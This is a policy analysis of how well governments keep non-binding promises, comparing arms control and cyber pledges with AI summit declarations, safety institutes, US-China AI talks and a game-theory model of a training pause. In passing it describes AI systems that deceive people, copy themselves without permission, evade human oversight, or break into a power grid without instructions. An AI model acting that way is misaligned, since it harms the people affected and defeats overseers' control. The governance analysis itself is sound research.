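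Much of this would probably have happened anyway. Once the Warsaw Pact had collapsed, American nuclear shells in West Germany could have hit only Germany or countries that were becoming friendly, and many naval officers were glad to be rid of weapons that complicated port visits. Moscow badly needed to get its warheads out of the other Soviet republics. The announcements let each side do quickly what it already wanted, with some assurance that the other would not exploit it. As Russia's conventional army decayed in the 1990s, its generals came to value tactical nuclear weapons more, and the disputed remainder is in the category where a breach is hardest to detect. Washington's interests have changed too, and in 2023 Congress ordered the Navy to develop a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

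A treaty might have constrained Russia more. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, argues that binding treaties are the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave, though it admits that the commission set up under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles failed to deal with breaches. The test moratoria have outlasted both that treaty, which Washington left in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, which expired in February 2026.

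### Theft for companies

For years, American officials complained that Chinese military hackers were stealing designs, pricing information and negotiating positions from American firms and passing them to Chinese competitors. On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" such theft for commercial advantage. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline.

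The promise covered a narrow part of espionage. Either side could still hack the other's government, and Washington didn't want to stop doing so. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers, whom they linked to China, had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people, and the deal would have allowed it. American officials said that their agencies did not steal secrets for companies. If so, the United States promised only what it was already doing, and almost all the change the deal called for was on China's side.

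Xi had a strong reason to sign. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets, and at the end of August the *Washington Post* reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. Within two weeks, China sent its top security official to Washington. Xi then made the promise, and the United States never imposed the sanctions.

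The best public data on what happened next is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company had tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Successful break-ins by these groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years, but the decline had started in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the deal, and was steepest in the summer before Xi's visit. FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported that an attempt on an American firm took place the day after the announcement.

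FireEye gave publicity about the hacking, the American government's actions, and Xi's reforms of the Chinese military as possible reasons for the decline. Xi was then tightening control over scattered units and cracking down on corruption, which would have caught officers who hacked for private clients in their spare time. The timing of the decline fits all three reasons, but it fits the deal itself less well unless one counts changes made in anticipation of it, much as Simmons and Hopkins counted reforms that governments made before signing the IMF article.

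Some of the decline may also reflect better concealment. A security company can count only the intrusions it finds, and other analysts believe the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers are more careful.

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the theft was continuing, and in November it added that the intrusions had become more frequent and sophisticated. In December US prosecutors charged two men, who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security, over a hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. China denied the accusations. The Trade Representative had an incentive to overstate the problem because it was building a case for tariffs on Chinese goods, but Britain, Japan and other allies publicly supported the December accusation.

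The threat of sanctions seems to explain this record better than the agreement's wording does. Hacking fell while the threat was fresh and the visit mattered to Xi. Later, Washington was turning to tariffs over a long list of complaints, so Beijing would have gained much less by keeping this one promise. The United States also had little scope to retaliate in kind, because it had no programme of commercial theft to resume. Still, the deal gave other governments a definition to use. The G20 endorsed the same rule in November 2015, and Britain and Australia obtained their own versions from China.

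### Missile exports

In 1987 the G7 governments agreed to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Their agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, now has 35 members, who decide by consensus. The US State Department describes it as voluntary and non-binding, with no compliance or verification provisions of its own. Members apply a common list of controlled items through their national export laws. Under the strictest rule, they should almost never sell complete rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, who undertake to consult it before making the sale themselves.

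In 1990 Congress backed these guidelines with penalties for foreign companies that trade in the listed goods. The law requires the president to penalise such companies, usually by barring them from American government contracts and export licences for at least two years, though he may waive the penalty. The law generally exempts sales that a member government has authorised, which gives exporting countries a reason to join.

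US sanctions have changed some large states' conduct. In 1992 Washington penalised a Russian company that was selling India rocket engines and the technology to make them. The next year Russia agreed to sell only the engines. In return it gained access to the market for launching American satellites and a place in the space station programme, and it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. The Russian government was short of money and wanted both benefits, so the case shows the influence of rewards as much as that of penalties.

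China's record is less consistent. The United States penalised Chinese companies in 1991 over missile sales to Pakistan, and lifted the penalties in 1992 after China promised to observe the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines. It imposed new penalties in 1993 after concluding that the trade had continued, and lifted them a year later in return for another promise. China published its own missile export controls in 2002 and applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members have not admitted it. Its large transfers of complete missiles seem to have stopped, but the United States has continued to complain about transfers of parts and materials.

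The Missile Technology Control Regime still has two weaknesses. North Korea never wanted access to American contracts, so the risk of being denied them did not stop it from selling missiles to Iran, Pakistan and others. Members also reinterpret the guidelines when following them becomes expensive. After China, which is not a member, began selling armed drones to customers Washington had refused, the Trump administration announced in July 2020 that it would treat large but slow drones as less restricted items. It did not need other members' consent, because each member applies the guidelines for itself.

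Consensus also protects members from being condemned by the others. The State Department's review records that Russia signed a partnership treaty with North Korea in June 2024 that promises cooperation in fields including space, which shares much of its technology with missiles. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much Russia has handed over. If the other members wanted the regime to condemn Russia's conduct, Russia could block the decision by objecting.

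### Missiles against satellites

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile fired from the ground. Five months later the United States promised not to carry out such destructive tests and said it wanted this restraint to become an international norm (Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). More than thirty other governments have since made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 155 votes to nine, with China and Russia voting against.

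Few breaches would be easier to detect than a destructive anti-satellite missile test, because radars in several countries can track the fragments. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 fragments, over 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later. The fragments threaten everybody's satellites, including those of the state that fired, so even a state with no regard for the norm has some reason not to test.

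The United States has kept its promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but it gave up very little. It had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, and the Secure World Foundation, which welcomed the pledge, said it formalised what had been implicit policy since then (SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, 2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that Washington had not announced any intention of fielding a dedicated anti-satellite missile since the Cold War. The pledge's wording also leaves room to develop one, because a state can fire a missile at an imaginary point in orbit and learn much of what it needs without hitting anything. Russia tested this way until 2021.

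Most of the other governments that joined the pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests have no such missiles. Of the four states that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has made the pledge, while Russia, China and India have not. Russia and China say they prefer a binding treaty against weapons in space. The United States replies that their draft has no means of verification and would not cover ground-based missiles, which both countries have. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that the United States has not written its own pledge into law.

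The contest has moved to weapons that the pledge doesn't cover. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported in September that Washington had acknowledged operating weapons in orbit. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reported in December that senior American defence officials acknowledge a new phase of military rivalry there. A government can keep its promise about missiles while building a more useful weapon, much as claimants in the South China Sea left empty reefs alone and enlarged the ones they held.

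### Which promises lasted

| Promise | Visibility of a breach | Gain from cheating | Reciprocity | Threat of punishment | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratoria | High above about 500 tonnes, poor for much smaller tests | Small for the US and Russia, larger for China | Strong, since rivals would test too | Condemnation, little else | No open test by the five since 1996, with disputes over very small ones |
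| Tactical weapons cuts, 1991 | High for units and ships, very low for stored warheads | Small at first, larger for Russia later | Strong in 1991, weak afterwards | None | Largely carried out, with a disputed remainder |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Patchy, often months or years late | Large | Weak | Sanctions, credible in 2015 | Theft fell, mostly before the deal, then resumed |
| Missile exports | Moderate, mainly through intelligence | Moderate, in money and influence | Weak | American sanctions | Slowed several programmes but leaked |
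| Anti-satellite tests | Very high | Small for those who joined | None yet from China or Russia | None | Kept by the United States |

The promises that lasted best are those where a significant breach would be obvious and bring little benefit. Limits on nuclear testing have further protection because a rival can immediately respond with its own test. The cyber deal had none of these advantages and did worst, and it seems to have worked only while sanctions were imminent. American penalties had a more lasting effect on missile exports, where they remained in law for decades and applied to companies that wanted American business. No independent body could rule on a breach of any of these promises, but the CTBTO could at least publish data on nuclear tests that neither the accuser nor the accused had supplied.

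Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters. Visible breaches and small gains mostly occur together, perhaps partly because of the selection effect, so their effects can't be separated. The anti-satellite pledge is only four years old, and the missile regime would look like a failure if judged by North Korea's exports. China's test moratorium is the closest example of a great power giving up something valuable for decades without a binding treaty in force, but the United States now disputes its record.

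## What have governments promised about advanced AI, and what have they done?

Since November 2023, governments have adopted five prominent texts on AI at international meetings, none of them legally binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but no signatory had ratified it by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026). Few of governments' promises about AI are precise enough for anyone to say what would breach them, and in arms control, governments kept their non-binding promises best where everyone could see a breach.

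### Bletchley and Seoul

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because people might lose control of systems whose abilities they don't fully understand. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network on frontier safety, and develop national policies based on risk, which could differ from country to country. They only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

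A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU met the main Western AI companies and recognised the importance of governments and developers working together.

In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the most specific of the five texts on safety. It describes two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. By the next summit, in France, the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless someone took precautions.

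They planned to work with companies and academics "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so a government could keep this commitment by trying to draft a proposal and failing. The UK government, which was one of the hosts, described the plan in firmer terms in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

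China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either. Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul but had not signed at Bletchley.

### Paris, New Delhi and North Carolina

The closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), held in France in February, deals mainly with access to AI in poorer countries, open models, jobs and energy use. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed it. The signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul and promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to reliable information, but they don't mention thresholds. The summit's concrete results were a platform for public-interest AI projects and an observatory on AI's energy use.

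China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. British officials denied that they were following Washington. But Britain has signed the same ones of the five texts as the United States, and a year after Paris it endorsed one that was no firmer on global governance or national security.

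The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 had the support of 88 countries and organisations, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list later grew to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, and includes the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". On security, governments recognise the importance of secure systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. Elsewhere, they mostly "take note of" platforms and handbooks, which in diplomatic usage acknowledges that a document exists without endorsing it. Even so, Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reported that the American delegation used the meeting to caution against centralised global control of AI.

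In September 2026, G20 ministers agreed the 24 Carolina Principles, all of which are only aims. Governments aim to rely on existing rules, add new regulation only where there are gaps, and consider what their people lose when AI adoption is delayed. In a separate ministerial statement, the G20 affirmed that consumers will determine, through free competition, which AI models best meet their needs.

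Washington asked for no new oversight bodies. The text comes closest to this when it calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. A government that set up an AI regulator could still say that it was filling a gap, as the principles permit. Stan argues that such language matters anyway, because national officials treat it as a reference point for what they may do. That is plausible for governments that haven't yet decided on an approach, but less so for the EU, which already had a general AI law.

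### Was wider agreement bought with weaker text?

| Text | States that signed | US | China | Most specific undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support a research network on frontier safety |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Work on risk thresholds before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Start a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue |
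| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | None beyond voluntary platforms |
| Carolina, September 2026 | G20 members | Yes | Yes | Build national policies informed by the principles |

The number of states signing more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the text lost nearly everything about dangerous models. Governments may have accepted weaker wording to gain signatures, but the summits also differed in other ways. Attendance at Bletchley was by invitation, so its total of 28 states partly reflects how many were invited. The hosts also chose different subjects, and a government that signs a text about access to AI has not necessarily rejected one about safety.

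The newcomers can't explain the whole change, because the old signatories accepted it too. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. These 26 governments agreed in 2023 that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm, and in 2026 they endorsed a declaration on AI that didn't mention risk. Paris is also evidence against a simple trade of safety language for signatures. The text there was much softer on safety than Seoul's, but two of the most important countries didn't sign it.

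A better explanation is that the wording depends on a few governments whose absence would make the text look pointless, and that agreement between the United States and China matters more than consensus among all the participants. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and opposed international governance of AI, so no host who wanted an American signature after that could have revived the thresholds. China stayed out of the only text that described dangerous capabilities in detail and set a date for work on them. It may have had other reasons, since American allies dominated the testing work by then, but its choices fit this explanation.

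Wide agreement does not always require vague wording. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has the backing of 193 countries, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, and includes a plain statement that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or to score citizens' social behaviour. China accepted it and still runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. A government that expects no consequences can sign precise language as easily as vague language, so other governments learn little more when it signs a strong text than when it signs a weak one.

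### A UN panel, company reports and a call for control

Outside the summits, governments promised in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on how to govern it. In August 2025 the Assembly decided that the panel would have 40 members and write a yearly report describing the evidence without prescribing policy. It limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections, and scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

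The Group of Seven focused on companies. In October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima process, its governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD to run a reporting framework, in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they assess and manage risks. The OECD published the first reports in April 2025, from about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The governments kept their promise, which was only to set up the system. But nobody grades the answers or inspects the companies, as FATF's evaluators do with governments, and a developer that doesn't report faces no penalty. The framework may help companies compare methods, but it is unlikely to expose a company that skimps on safety.

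In September 2026, weeks after the G20 meeting in North Carolina, 20 countries and the EU backed a call for advanced AI to remain under meaningful human control. They also wanted talks on an international institution that could help set common standards. *World leaders want AI to remain under human control* (El Khyat, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the supporters, but not the United States or China.

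Several of these governments belong to the G20. Canada, for example, asked for talks about an international institution just after joining a consensus on preserving national sovereignty in AI governance. The two positions are formally compatible, because the Carolina text allows for international discussions. But Canada's request suggests that the principles did little to restrain the governments that Washington most wanted to restrain. Canada argued for more attention to public trust and safety both before and after the G20 meeting.

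### Safety institutes after a change of government

A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers. Britain announced the first at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the Biden administration announced an American one the same week. At Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley affirmed that they would coordinate on the science of AI safety (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). They said their institutes planned to share methods and test data "as appropriate". An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

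The British institute has survived two changes of prime minister. After Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* presented the institute as Britain's route to leadership on AI safety. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than on bias. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has given it a larger role. His government's latest Budget includes £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

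Under Biden, the American institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that it could test their models before release. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order on which much of Biden's AI policy rested, and the institute's director left soon afterwards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But it kept its agreements with the companies and continued to test models, including Chinese ones. The international network later dropped "safety" from its name too.

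Neither Britain nor the United States abolished its institute, but both changed its purpose, and the Seoul texts did not visibly prevent this. The institutes lasted because each new government had a use for a body that could assess what the models can do. Both countries are home to most of the Western frontier companies and would very likely have built that capacity without the summits. The summits may have mattered more for Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore, which all set up or named institutes in 2024. They had few frontier developers to test, and a place in an international network gave them a reason to start.

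### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading developers, have promised each other less than the summit texts might suggest. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This committed the United States to nothing new, since it had already said the same about its own weapons in 2022, as had Britain and France. It was a new public position for China, but China probably gave up little either, because the Communist Party leadership has always kept nuclear forces under tight central control.

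Outsiders cannot check whether they are keeping this promise, because both command systems are secret. The promise also covers only the final decision. Suppose a president has eight minutes to respond to a warning, and an AI system has identified the attack, estimated its size and recommended one of three responses. A human still decides, but the system has shaped nearly everything about the choice. The two leaders did not say how much of this their promise allows.

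The United States and China also agreed to talk about AI more generally, but these talks were no more successful at first. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The next leaders' agreement, reached at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, was to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both points and said the next round would take place in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

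An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone's instructions, because Beijing would need to know quickly that this was an accident. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Without those rules, each government is free to withhold anything embarrassing.

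By 11 November the dialogue had started, but the channel was still being set up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were establishing a direct line so that either could warn the other promptly, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The article mentions no agreed definition of an incident and no duty to report one. There seems to be no public record of anything more from the November round, though the two governments may have made agreements they have not announced.

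Past channels between the United States and China are a reason for caution. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline from the 2015 deal on commercial hacking did not keep the hacking from resuming. A hotline helps most when neither government wants the crisis, as would be likely after an accident.

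### What became of six promises

| Promise | Result by early December 2026 | Would the states have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Build shared scientific evidence on frontier risks (Bletchley) | Kept | Britain probably, the others probably not together |
| Work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit (Seoul) | Dropped | Some set their own thresholds separately |
| Share methods and tests between safety institutes (Seoul) | Partly kept | Britain and the United States largely |
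| Start a UN panel and dialogue (Paris) | Kept | Yes, since they had already promised it at the UN |
| Keep human control of nuclear use (Biden and Xi) | Untestable | Almost certainly the US, probably China |
| Hold an AI dialogue and open an incident channel (Trump and Xi) | Partly kept | Too early to tell |

The scientific promise has the best record. At Bletchley, Britain commissioned a report on the state of the science from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it, though Washington reportedly withheld its support from the second edition. Britain had planned the report before the declaration, so the declaration was not the reason for it. But the agreement made some difference, because a British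 report without those advisers would have carried less weight in Beijing or New Delhi. The participants gave up almost nothing, and the report has not obliged any of them to change a policy.

The clearest failure is that the shared thresholds Seoul was supposed to produce never appeared. Ministers had nine months before Paris, but the Paris text contains no proposal, progress report or new date. Nor do the New Delhi and Carolina texts. Several companies have published their own thresholds, and the EU gave final approval to a law containing one on 21 May 2024, the day before the Seoul statement. These thresholds differ, and the companies and governments behind them were acting for their own reasons.

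The promise most likely lapsed for ordinary reasons. France hosted the next meeting and wanted to discuss something else, the American government changed, and the signatories had made the promise jointly, so no single signatory was late. There was no secretariat to ask about the promise, so it lapsed without anyone having to withdraw it. Neither of the two schools of thought on compliance explains this very well. The wording was loose, but every signatory understood it, and a committee of officials could have drafted a proposal in a few months. The signatories also had little to gain by cheating, since a proposal would have bound nobody.

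For the institutes, "partly kept" means that work continued after its sponsors lost interest in the original purpose. Members of the network ran joint tests to see whether different teams would get the same results from the same model. Downs expected this sort of coordination to need little enforcement, and it stops well short of testing one another's most advanced models before release.

When the signatories in Paris "reaffirmed" the commitment to create a UN panel, all UN members had already accepted it five months before. The United States did not sign in Paris and opposed the panel's appointment, but could not prevent it because the General Assembly can decide by majority. Because of that opposition, the panel may struggle to get information from American companies, which include most of the world's leading developers. Still, the panel exists, unlike the proposals that ministers promised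 in Seoul.

Governments kept two of the six promises in full. Neither involved slowing AI development, opening a model to inspection or refusing a company permission to release one. The promise on thresholds came closest to such a constraint, since agreeing on a threshold raises the question of what happens when a model crosses it.

### The Manchester Compact and the Miami summit

Burnham wants to try again through the G20, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027. In September 2026 he told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed the Manchester Compact, which would ask governments to agree on human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards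 against misuse. The compact is still only a proposal (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026), and Burnham is asking other governments to support it.

The four parts would require very different amounts of change. Incident reporting would require the least, and the United States and China have already accepted a version of it between themselves, although they have not settled what counts as an incident. Few governments would object to a general commitment to safeguards against misuse. Independent checks could require much more. If they were mandatory before release, a company might have to delay a model while its rivals went ahead. If each government could decide which checks were appropriate, existing voluntary arrangements would probably comply. Human intervention is the hardest to assess, because almost every developer would say that its staff can already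 switch a system off.

The G20 decides by consensus, so Burnham needs the agreement of both the US and China. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", though Burnham says the president has acknowledged some of the risks. The ministers who met in North Carolina also agreed to rely on existing frameworks wherever they could. Burnham could get everyone to sign by letting each government decide what "independent" means, or he could insist on a stronger definition and accept fewer signatures. The second option would resemble what happened in Seoul, where a smaller group produced the more specific text but did not follow up on it.

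As of 5 December, the G20 leaders had not yet held their Miami summit, which is due on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists AI among the subjects. *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026* (Волков, 2026) reports that Russia will send its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to set out standards for discussion beforehand. If the leaders' text mentions incident reporting or independent checks, Burnham can build on that in 2027. If it only endorses the Carolina Principles, he will have to reopen a text that every member has just accepted to add them.

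## Would states racing to build advanced AI keep a promise to hold back?

No government has yet promised to slow its own AI developers, so there is no record of how long such a promise would last. The pledges on arms and cyber operations held best when states gained little by cheating, so the first question is how much a government would gain by breaking an AI promise while the others kept theirs.

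### Promises sorted by temptation

| Promise | What a lone violator could gain | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other governments about serious incidents | Less embarrassment, and secrecy about what its systems can do | Low |
| Share methods for testing models | Almost nothing | Low |
| Publish evidence that a model is safe | Earlier releases, and fewer details for rivals to copy | Moderate |
| Let outsiders test models before release | Earlier releases, and better protection of company secrets | Moderate |
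| Limit the computing power used in training | A more capable model than anyone else has | High |
| Refrain from using AI to improve AI | A lead that might widen by itself | Possibly the highest |

So far, the United States and China have only made each other promises about AI development that they have little temptation to break. They announced a dialogue and an incident channel in September and also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A government that stays silent after an accident risks retaliation if the accident looks like an attack, so it usually has good reason to use the channel.

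Governments may be tempted to break even these promises. A warning may reveal a system that rivals didn't know about. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen also shows someone trying to make one which questions to ask, so governments will keep some methods to themselves. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the two governments have still not said publicly which incidents call for a warning, so one that kept quiet could later argue that the incident wasn't serious enough to report.

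Publishing safety evidence can put a developer at a disadvantage. A useful report describes what a model can do and how it was tested, which helps competitors, and preparing it can delay a release. A government whose companies publish nothing can still read what everyone else publishes. The gain from withholding reports is modest, though, and rivals will soon notice a missing one. They are less likely to notice that a published report omits the worst result.

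Limits on training, or on AI that improves AI, are much harder to keep. A developer that uses each model to help build the next may progress faster with each one, and a government that secretly allowed this while its rivals waited might gain a lead they could not close. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, because a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress even if very capable AI systems did the research.

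### A promise between two states

Suppose two states promise to limit training. In each period, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5. The other discovers the breach after *k* periods, and from then on both race. Later payoffs are discounted by a factor *d*, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues.

Keeping the promise brings 3 in every period, which adds up to 3 / (1 − *d*). Breaking it brings 5 in each of the first *k* periods and 1 in every later one, which adds up to (5 − 4*d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*). The promise therefore holds if

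*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what cheating adds to a state's payoff each period, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls once the other state discovers the breach. At *d* = 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth 28.7 if the other state takes six periods to notice and 30.9 if it takes seven, so the other state must notice within six periods for cheating to be the worse choice.

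Other payoffs give very different answers:

| Case | Both hold back | Both race | Lone racer | Threshold for *d*ᵏ | Longest safe delay at *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Large prize | 3 | 1 | 50 | 0.96 | None |
| Shared disaster | 3 | −20 | 5 | 0.08 | 23 periods |
| Large prize and shared disaster | 3 | −20 | 50 | 0.67 | 3 periods |

A payoff of 50 represents a lead that the winner could turn into lasting military or economic dominance. The threshold is then 47/49, so the promise fails even if the other state notices cheating after a single period, and faster inspection can't fix this. Cheating yields 59 and honesty 30, so a cheater would have to lose 29 in some other way for the promise to hold. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement without strong enforcement and assumes that the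 great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In this case, the damage to a cheater's reputation would have to be nearly as large as the whole value of the agreement.

The −20 stands for a belief that if both states race, they will probably lose control of what they build. A cheater then loses so much once discovered that the promise holds even if a breach goes unnoticed for 23 periods. If the prize is also 50, the promise holds only if the other state notices a breach within three periods.

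### What the model leaves out

The shared-disaster case relies on each state's threat to resume racing if the other cheats, but a state might not carry out that threat. If racing would bring disaster on both, it may prefer to stay paused and accept second place. A state that expects this of its rival has little reason to fear being caught cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), includes this choice in a more detailed model of a pause between a leading and a following country. In Gan's example, a state that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it waits, so it restarts. The example puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent when one country races and 40 per cent when both do. If the chance when both race rises above about 53 per cent and nothing else changes, waiting becomes the better choice under Gan's formula. Greater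 danger makes both states want an agreement more, but past some point it also makes their threats to restart after a breach less believable.

The payoff of 5 for racing alone also leaves out the risk to the racer. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else. Suppose that racing alone brings the outcome valued at −20 with probability *p*. The average payoff is then 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*, which falls to 3 when *p* is 8 per cent. A government that put the risk above 8 per cent would hold back even if it could race without being caught.

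Other omissions from the model make the promise look safer than it is. Payoffs are the same in every period, whereas a lead in AI may grow, and a cheater would keep its lead after the other state found out. No state in the model is wrongly accused of cheating, but real evidence would be patchy, and a false accusation could end a promise that both sides were keeping. The model also has only two players, but the American government would have to restrain several competing companies, and a third country could catch up while the two leaders waited.

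### What a lead of a few months means

The payoffs are invented, but the gap between America and China affects how much a secret programme could gain and how quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

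Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile". Chinese models still trailed in cyber tasks, and The Decoder reported a British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's output).

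AI models now improve a lot in a few months. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without that ability have improved by only 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and its o3 scored 147 seven months later. The average American lead is therefore roughly the gap between those two models.

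Gan estimated that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because the follower gets most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas and has less to absorb as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause.

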